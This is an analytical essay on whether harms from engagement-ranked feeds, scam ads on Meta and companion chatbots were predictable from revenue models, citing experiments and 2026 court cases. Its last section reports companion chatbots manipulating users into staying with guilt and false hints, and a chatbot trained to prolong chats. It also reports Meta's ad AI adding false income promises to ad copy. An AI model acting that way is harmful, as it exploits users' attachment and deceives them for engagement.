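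Engagement means measured use of a product, such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. A feed ranked for engagement predicts how a user will react to each post, scores the posts on those predictions, and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) calls this engagement-based ranking and notes that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

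Machine learning supplies the chances, but people at the company choose the weights. Suppose a feed has to order a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's jibe about a politician, and a like has a weight of 1:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 2 | Score if a comment has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Political jibe | 5% | 4% | 0.13 | 0.45 |

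If the feed counts a comment as two likes, it ranks the photo above the jibe. The order reverses at a weight of five, so at ten the jibe comes first. The posts, the user and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same, so a test of how well the software predicts reactions would not reveal the change.

Real weights can be more lopsided than this. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The code also subtracted heavily from a post's score for the chance that the user would report it, so a post that provoked replies could still rank low.

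### How time spent becomes advertising revenue

A social network's daily income from one user is roughly the minutes the person spends on it, times the ads shown per minute, times the price of showing an ad. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes a day on an app that shows one ad a minute, and advertisers pay $10 per thousand showings. The company earns 30 cents a day from that person. If a new ranking keeps the person there for five more minutes, the company earns 35 cents. Across 100 million users, the extra five cents each adds up to $5 million a day.

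This exaggerates the gain, because advertisers have limited budgets, so the price of an ad tends to fall as the company shows more of them, and a user who comes to dislike the app may leave for good. But it explains why a company might end up with an angrier feed without anybody wanting one. Engineers try two versions of the ranking on random groups of users and keep the version whose users stay longer. Milli and colleagues cite internal tests of this kind at Twitter, where users spent more time on the ranked feed than on a chronological one.

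Subscription services also benefit when people spend more time on them. Netflix started the next episode automatically in the years when it carried no ads, because people who watch a lot are less likely to cancel. But a subscription service gains almost nothing from an extra hour watched by someone who was going to renew anyway, while a network funded by ads can earn ad revenue from that hour.

### The early warnings

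In February 2013 Tristan Harris, then a product manager at Google, circulated a slide presentation called *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention* among colleagues. He argued that a few designers were shaping how millions of people spent their attention, and that their products exploited psychological weaknesses. This was an early and clear warning about compulsive use, but it wasn't really a forecast based on advertising revenue, because the companies he singled out were Google, Facebook and Apple, and Apple made its money by selling devices.

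Ethan Zuckerman, who helped invent the pop-up ad, came closer in his August 2014 *Atlantic* essay, *The Internet's Original Sin*. He blamed advertising for rewarding pages that attract clicks over pages that make people think, and proposed that users pay for services instead. He was writing about the web in general, and his main concern was surveillance.

In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci linked YouTube's recommendations to its business model in a *New York Times* essay titled *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. She had noticed that YouTube recommended more extreme material after videos of political rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. She argued that Google earns more the longer people watch, because it sells their attention to advertisers. She suggested that the algorithm recommended videos more extreme than the ones people started with because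 those videos kept them watching. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps refilling the plate with sugary, fatty food.

In her essay, she predicts that people will consume more than is good for them and that what they consume will become more extreme.

### Compulsive use

Compulsive use is hard to distinguish from enthusiasm because both involve heavy use. To tell them apart, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones for *Digital Addiction* (2022) and gave a random group an app that let them set daily limits on their own future use. Someone who already uses social media exactly as much as they want has no reason to set a limit.

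Many people set limits, although nobody paid them to cut down. The group with the app spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less) on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers than people without it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also paid a separate, randomly chosen group to use these apps less for three weeks. Their use fell by nearly an hour a day and was still about 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. The economists fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours.

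The 16% figure is more reliable than the 31%, which depends on the model's assumptions about how habits form. Neither figure shows how much the ranking itself contributes, since people might struggle to put down any app that their friends use. The experiments on chronological feeds suggest that ranking does contribute, because people spend less time on the same app when it stops ranking posts for them. The evidence for this forecast is therefore good, at least for adults. No experiment has measured how much of the problem comes from the revenue model by comparing two otherwise similar networks, one funded by ads and one by subscriptions.

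### Angry and divisive posts

People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might simply reflect the user's taste. To account for this, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, unlabelled and mixed together in random order.

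The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed vary among themselves:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
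| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. That is a substantial difference, and users do not seem to have wanted it. They valued the political tweets that Twitter selected for them less than those in the chronological feed, as the last row shows.

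Milli and colleagues hypothesized in advance that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry. Companies test their rankings for whether users come back, and people should come back to what makes them feel good. This was a sensible inference from the company's interests, but while readers felt slightly happier, they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The result is a reason to be cautious about forecasts from revenue. The same revenue model can support a forecast of a pleasant feed or an enraging one, and a forecaster needs some knowledge of what people reply to in order to choose between them.

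Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the tweets that each user said they valued most. It was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It included attacks on the reader's opponents about as often as the ranked feed did. So giving users what they ask for might worsen some of the problems that critics attribute to engagement ranking, including the "filter bubble" of agreeable opinions.

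The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study covers one network in one month. It also can't measure the effect of people learning to write angrier tweets because the algorithm promotes such tweets. That would make both feeds angrier, so the comparison would understate the harm.

The evidence for Tufekci's more specific claim about YouTube is weaker. Milli and colleagues summarise later research, which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many of those viewers were already looking for such videos.

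### Political polarisation

If a ranked feed of tweets makes people feel worse about their political opponents, the effect should build up over months. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested this during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of users for three months. Their samples included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

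People on the chronological feed spent much less time on both networks, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But neither their dislike of the other party nor their opinions on political issues changed by a statistically significant amount.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for a random group within a sample of some 23,000 users. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party. In another experiment from the same project, removing reshared posts also had no detectable effect on beliefs.

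A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others.

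The researchers asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2 points warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more became about 2 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in the country as a whole.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. Piccardi's team changed the amount of hostility directly. Guess's team changed the ranking, which altered hostility only as a side effect. The chronological feed also contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which may have offset some of the benefit. If switching off the ranking removed a quarter as much hostility as the extension did, and feelings responded in proportion, the shift would be about half a point out of 100, which even a study of 20,000 people could miss.

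Milli and colleagues point out that the large experiments changed the feed for only a few people, so they could not capture how ranking changes what politicians and newspapers choose to publish. If every party has learned to write for the algorithm, moving one voter to a chronological feed won't change what the parties write.

But other evidence counts against blaming feeds for most of the trend. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2017) found that polarisation had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, such as people over 75. Older people may have absorbed some online anger through television. Still, if feeds were the main cause, polarisation should not have grown most among the people who see them least.

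### What courts decided in 2026

In March 2026, juries in two states found against social media companies within a day of each other. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

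US law shields websites from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed about a week later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

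New Mexico sued Meta under a state consumer protection law. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. TechSpot's *Meta's child-safety failures will cost it another $567 million* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had misled consumers about safety and exposed children to harm. The case also concerned child sexual exploitation, so the penalty does not measure the damage done by ranking.

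Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase in August. He ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance and contributed significantly to the state's youth mental health crisis, and he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. He also limited New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month on the two networks combined. But TechSpot notes that he declined to order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, citing free speech, technical difficulty and competition. Meta said that it would appeal and that the claims misrepresented the facts, as the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports. (A New Mexico judge's $25 billion order against Meta in October came from a separate case, about misleading Facebook users on matters such as privacy and hate speech, according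 to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*.)

Later that month Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed, but the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (ABC News, 2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift.

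About $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. If they do, Meta will also tighten its daily limit and block teenagers for longer at night. Those terms make sense if Meta fears that teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram will open TikTok. In that case, competition adds to the pressure from advertising to keep children scrolling.

The payments do little to change that pressure. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the $942 million it owes in New Mexico is less than six days' profit. More importantly, the sum doesn't grow with the time teenagers spend on its platforms, so an extra minute still earns Meta as much as before. The time limits and the threat of further lawsuits are likely to matter more.

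Thousands of other lawsuits are still pending, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers who said they had developed depression and eating disorders, won't produce a verdict to compare with the first because the defendants settled. Meta settled with both plaintiffs around the start of the trial in October, and Snap, the last defendant, settled in November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

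A jury and an experiment can seem to disagree and both be right. The Los Angeles jurors heard detailed evidence about one woman's life and had to decide whether negligence contributed substantially to her suffering. An experiment estimates an average over many people, most of whom may be fine. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. This small average gain is compatible with severe harm to a few people.

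There is also very little experimental evidence about children. The two teenagers in the second Los Angeles case said they had started using YouTube at about 3 and the other platforms at about 9, and researchers can't ethically assign nine-year-olds to use Instagram for years. The verdicts are serious evidence that particular companies behaved negligently or misled the public, but they don't show how much of the rise in teenage depression came from feeds.

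### Which predictions held

The verdict for compulsive use is "revenue alone". In 2018, Tufekci explained why a company paid by advertisers would show people more content than they wanted, four years before Allcott, Gentzkow and Song published their measurements. Her argument relied only on the familiar fact that websites can recommend things. Confidence should be moderate because Netflix, a subscription service, also had reasons to encourage bingeing, and we lack the comparison between revenue models that would settle the matter.

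The verdict for angry and divisive posts is "both needed", meaning that a forecaster had to know about both the business model and the technology. Public facts about advertising were enough to predict that Twitter would favour whatever held attention. Predicting that this would be anger also required knowing how the ranking learned from replies and from how long users lingered on posts, and that people reply to what annoys them. How such algorithms behaved was still disputed in 2018, and in 2023 researchers who reasoned from users' return visits expected readers to come away less angry.

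Polarisation looks like a false alarm, meaning a forecast harm that did not occur by the stated time or occurred on a far smaller scale. Piccardi's team showed that hostile posts shift feelings a little, so the mechanism is real. The mistake was to infer what people would come to believe from what companies would show them. How a company makes money is good evidence of what it will show people, because it controls what they see and profits from it. Political beliefs also depend on family, television and the parties themselves, and Meta earns nothing extra when a user's opinion of the other party falls.

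It isn't yet clear whether the harm to teenagers' mental health could have been predicted from the business model. Anyone who knew how Instagram made money could have predicted that Meta would want teenagers to spend more time there. But how many of them would become ill as a result is a medical question, and the experiments that could answer it have mostly involved adults.

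## Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Social networks sell their users' attention to anyone who can pay, including criminals. Someone who promotes a fake investment scheme on Facebook pays Meta just as an honest shop would, and Meta collects the fee whether or not the victims recover their money. Brin and Page worried that search engines would favour lawful advertisers, but when the advertiser is a fraudster, users can lose their savings, a loss that does not appear in the platform's accounts.

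### When fraud pays the platform

Suppose that removing a group of fraudulent ads would cost a platform R dollars. If it leaves them up, there is a probability p that a regulator or court will punish it, at a cost of S dollars. A platform that cares only about money will leave the ads up as long as

R > p × S

If a platform earns $100 million from scam ads and estimates a one-in-four chance of a $200 million fine, the expected penalty is only $50 million, so it keeps the ads.

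R is usually smaller than the amount the fraudsters pay, because other advertisers would take their place. Suppose a scammer bids $12 for an ad space, two honest shops bid $10 and $9, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The platform gets $10 from the scammer. Without him it would get $9 from the shop that bid $10, so his presence earns it only $1. But scammers can also raise the platform's income from auctions they lose. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed against Meta in California, argues that scammers drive up prices for legitimate advertisers. If the scammer had bid $9.50, he would have lost, but the shop that bid $10 would have paid $9.50 instead of $9.

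### Meta's internal documents

On November 6, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published the first of several articles about scam ads, based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them among the prize-winning articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. This category included illegal casinos and banned medical products. Staff estimated that scam ads with clear signs of fraud were shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year. Victims probably lose more than Meta earns from these ads, because scammers have to pay for the ads out of what they take.

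Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents presented a selective view, and he disputed several of them:

| What the documents showed | Stone's reply |
|---|---|
| Scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and the true figure was lower; he gave no new one |
| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspect advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
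| Leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation | That is not the company's policy |

Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's software estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Suppose that wrongly banning an honest advertiser does W of damage and sparing a fraudster does F. If the probability of fraud is p, a ban is worthwhile when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × W. A 95% threshold therefore makes sense only if W is 19 times F. That ratio might be reasonable if F includes only the cost to Meta, but it is hard to justify if F also includes victims' losses.

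Meta made suspected fraudsters below the threshold for a ban pay more to win an ad auction. This reduced the number of scam ads but raised the income from each one that remained. Stone said the surcharge was meant to make scammers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the surcharge was not a way to make money from fraud, though it was more lenient than a ban.

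The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million for the half-year. Meta earned $3.5 billion in six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so the team could have given up only about 4% of that income. But Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a far bigger change than 0.15%. Either the limit was looser than it looks, as Stone suggested, or Meta expected honest advertisers to replace most of the lost income.

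The clearest evidence that Meta could have done more comes from its business in China, where companies buy ads aimed at people abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered Meta to close it.

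### The calculation with Meta's figures

Meta's staff regarded fines for scam ads as certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion. The riskiest ads brought in $7 billion a year. Even with a $1 billion fine, removing those ads would have cost Meta less than keeping them only if honest advertisers replaced more than $6 billion of a year's revenue. If the fines covered several years of conduct, Meta would have had even more financial reason to tolerate the ads.

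Meta's staff made much the same comparison in a November 2024 document, concluding that the $3.5 billion earned every six months almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

A platform can also reduce p without removing many ads. Regulators in Japan judged Meta's progress by searching its public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta's staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads so that regulators and journalists would find fewer. Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is true of the deleted ads, but a regulator who saw few fraudulent ads in the search results would have underestimated how many remained on the platforms.

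### Advertiser verification

A customer needs only an account to buy most ads on Facebook. Opening one takes an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Facebook doesn't check, so a banned fraudster can open another account. The obvious remedy is to check every advertiser's identity. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually do this, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

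Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its total revenue, which it would lose by blocking some of them. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion. Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

Taiwan's regulators ordered platforms to verify every advertiser, and Meta's staff wrote that each unverified scam ad would bring a fine of $180,000. If each ad earned Meta $100, the fines would equal the income even if the regulator caught only one ad in 1,800. Staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

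Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reported that ads for investment scams fell by 96% over a year, but that drop also reflects other measures, including an AI system that scans Meta's ads. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of verification alone. Even that figure overstates the worldwide benefit, because Meta's software showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead.

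In March 2026, Meta (2026) set a target of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as ice cream shops. Asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach", The Record reports. Santa Clara County puts Meta's 2025 ad revenue at over $196 billion, so the unverified tenth would be almost $20 billion, more than the disputed $16 billion. The target will therefore help only if Meta judges accurately which businesses are low-risk.

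Verification can also fail. Half of the advertising from Chinese agencies that Meta newly verified in 2024 broke Meta's rules, and consultants working for the company found that fraudsters used AI to forge identity documents.

### Lawsuits and the European Commission

Victims who sue Meta in the United States have had little success so far. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two suits over Facebook ads for fraudulent schemes in Chinese penny stocks. In March 2026 a judge ruled that Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for users' posts, protected Meta in one suit, where the plaintiffs complained that algorithms had spread the ads. He let the other suit proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written part of the ads.

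In June he dismissed that case too. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write false statements that led people to buy shares, the claim was one of securities fraud, and a federal law bars such suits under state law. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July. But American Banker reports that a suit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose likeness scammers used in cryptocurrency ads, has reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

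Governments may fare better, because they can sue under consumer protection laws without having bought shares. Santa Clara County sued in May 2026 on behalf of all Californians. On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over scam ads, according to its Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. Neither case has produced a judgment.

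The largest threat to Meta comes from the European Union. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

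If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. On 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the maximum is roughly $12 billion, or 12 times the penalties Meta had expected. If a quarter of the $7 billion comes from Europe, Meta would earn $1.75 billion a year there, and a 15% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to outweigh one year of that income. But Meta has kept earning since the Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024. Over three years the income would be $5.25 billion, and the chance would have to be about 44%. The longer a case takes, the larger or more likely the fine must be to outweigh the income.

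Making platforms repay victims would avoid this problem, because platforms would owe more when victims lost more. Meta's staff estimated that rules requiring repayment in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion.

### What AI adds

Generated faces, voices and text make scams cheaper to produce, while automated targeting helps scammers find people who will respond. There are no good measurements of either effect, but a rough calculation suggests that targeting matters more. Suppose a scammer spends $10,000 showing an ad and $500 making it. If AI makes production free, total costs fall by about 5%, but if better targeting doubles the number of people who respond, takings double. This leaves out scams that would be impossible without AI, such as a convincing video of a politician recommending an investment.

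Meta's advertising software can make a dubious offer more deceptive without being asked to. Horwitz tested it in November 2025 by buying ads that asked people whether they wanted a weekly return of 10%. Meta's Advantage+ system offered ten AI-made variations, with new pictures of people and text that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". He declined them, partly because some of the claims were false. His original ads reached more than 20,000 users and brought in over three dozen enquiries, and he told the people who replied that he was a reporter. One test can't show how often the software makes ads more deceptive.

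Ad targeting can harm people even if the scammer doesn't choose the audience. Meta's system shows people more ads like the ones they click on, so those who click on one scam ad are likely to see others. As a result, the people most easily fooled may see the most scam ads.

Fraud was growing before generative AI was widely available. Americans reported losing $134 million to social media scams in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $2.1 billion, about eight times the 2020 figure, so reported losses must have roughly doubled between 2019 and 2020. These figures also include scams that began with a message or a fake profile instead of an ad. By 2022, Meta's staff were describing a surge of accounts that impersonated celebrities and brands. AI has probably made the problem worse since then, but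 the Chinese team halved the share of revenue from banned ads while scammers had AI tools.

### Warnings and comparisons

Santa Clara County cites several warnings from before the Reuters investigation. In January 2025 the head of Britain's payments regulator said fraudsters were targeting Meta's platforms more than any others for the most common type of payment scam. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on Meta's role in May, and 42 state attorneys general demanded action in June. But these warnings came too late to count as forecasts, because the harm was already under way. In 2024 the British regulator had linked Meta's platforms to 54% of the previous year's payment scam losses.

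Forecasters predicted in 2018 that AI would automate fraud, but they were considering what criminals could do, not what an advertising company would tolerate. No earlier warning argued from Meta's revenue, so the verdict is "neither". The verdict reflects on the forecasters, because the facts they needed were public: Facebook charged for ads and accepted advertisers with hardly any checks. If someone used those facts before 2024 to predict that Facebook would tolerate fraud, the verdict should change to "revenue alone".

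Such a forecast would only partly meet the condition that a different revenue model would have changed the outcome. A network without ads couldn't earn money from scam ads, but scammers could still reach its users in other ways. Meta's staff estimated that users encountered 22 billion scam attempts a day that didn't involve paid ads, on top of the 15 billion scam ads.

Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising, yet Meta concluded in its own review in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google's. Meta's consultants in China likewise found TikTok stricter than Meta. Companies with the same revenue model can therefore differ in how much fraud they accept. A forecaster in 2015 could have predicted that Facebook would be tempted to accept fraudulent advertisements. To predict how many it would accept, the forecaster would also have needed to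 know how Facebook would check its advertisers and how severely governments would punish it.

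## Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character in conversations that can continue for months. Its maker usually charges users directly, whereas Meta earns its money from advertisers. Someone who has grown attached to a chatbot may keep paying even if it is making their life worse, so being able to cancel may not protect them.

### What attachment is worth to a company

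Replika gives each user a single companion. Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, hosts millions of user-created characters. Companion apps tend to charge $10 to $20 a month for extra features, according to Scientific American, and Replika makes people pay before their companion can be a "partner" or "spouse". Character.AI let people chat for free and charged $9.99 a month for features such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

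Suppose a companion chatbot charges $10 a month and a tenth of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays about $100. If attachment halves the cancellation rate, the average subscriber stays for twenty months and pays about $200. But the company has to pay for the computing power each message uses. If serving a subscriber costs $4 a month, the profit over ten months is about $60. If attached users stay twice as long but also chat twice as much, each costs $8 a month to serve, and the profit over twenty months falls to about $40.

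A company that earns its money from subscriptions therefore wants users who stay for years but don't talk too much. A company that sells advertising wants longer chats, because they leave room for more ads. Relying on investors also favors longer chats, because investors may value a young company by how many people use it and for how long.

Character.AI depended on investors. In 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users and was earning roughly $30 million a year, or 12.5 cents per user per month, while its computing bill was $10 million a month, or about 50 cents per user. In 2023, Victor and Clark reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Raise Funding as Meta Platforms Tests Rival* that the company was seeking more money four months after announcing that it had raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation.

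*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Robert Irvine and colleagues, 2023), published by the company behind the rival app Chai, describes how the company trained a chatbot to hold people's attention. The chatbot drafted several replies, a second model scored each on how likely it was to keep the user talking, and the chatbot sent the one with the best score. In tests on new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%.

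### Warnings from psychology and from commerce

People knew that users could become attached to chatbots long before anyone sold one. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum wrote in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that brief exposure to such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Nobody earned money from ELIZA, so a company's incentives can't explain the secretary's reaction.

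In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2012), Matthias Scheutz, who studies how people interact with robots, warned that a company could exploit owners' affection for a robot to get them to buy things. Guilt might stop a human friend from doing this, but it would not stop a robot. Scheutz was writing about robots that sell products, not chatbots that sell companionship, and he did not base his warning on any particular firm's revenue.

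There was evidence of harm from companion chatbots before Character.AI became popular. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed posts by Replika users and found that some had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and felt obliged to look after its supposed needs. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the danger to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check. The regulator based its order on what the chatbot said and who could use it, not on how Replika made money.

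### How the apps answer a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to talk them out of leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. 200 times per app, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. They judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving.

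| App | Showed ads | Sold premium features | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The average for the five apps other than Flourish is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. Its score of zero suggests that a chatbot doesn't have to try to keep users from leaving. But Flourish differs from the others in its purpose as well as its income, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of money. The way the other five apps earn money doesn't predict their scores very well either. Chai showed ads and had trained a chatbot to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest score of the five.

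The study also can't show whether any company intended these replies. Users write the characters on Character.AI, and a character may beg people to stay because its creator wanted melodrama or because the underlying model's training data included romantic fiction. But a company that profits from retention has little reason to remove such lines.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot they had built, then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure is that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×", but that ratio is large mainly because hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye, and the most effective tactic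 kept people about 82 seconds longer.

People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants said again that they wanted to leave.

Another 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 for a neutral farewell, 74 when the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, and 43 when it hinted that it had one more thing to say. The last figure was not significantly different from the neutral one. Companies may therefore lose users through crude manipulation, but the hint, which kept people talking longest, does not seem to drive them away.

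De Freitas and colleagues studied paid volunteers in single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot. They measured how many extra seconds the volunteers stayed in the chat, but nobody has shown that clingy goodbyes lead to longer subscriptions.

### Loneliness and well-being

There is quite good evidence that companion chatbots can help over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, another paper from De Freitas's group, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of use, people felt less lonely after their chats, apparently because the chatbot made them feel heard. They also underestimated how much it helped.

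A week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends. The best-known study of regular users is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories.

Heavier users generally reported higher well-being. But people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and the gap was wider among those who confided more. In human friendships, confiding usually goes with feeling better. The researchers suggest that one reason for the difference may be that a chatbot cannot share anything personal in return (Stanford University, 2026).

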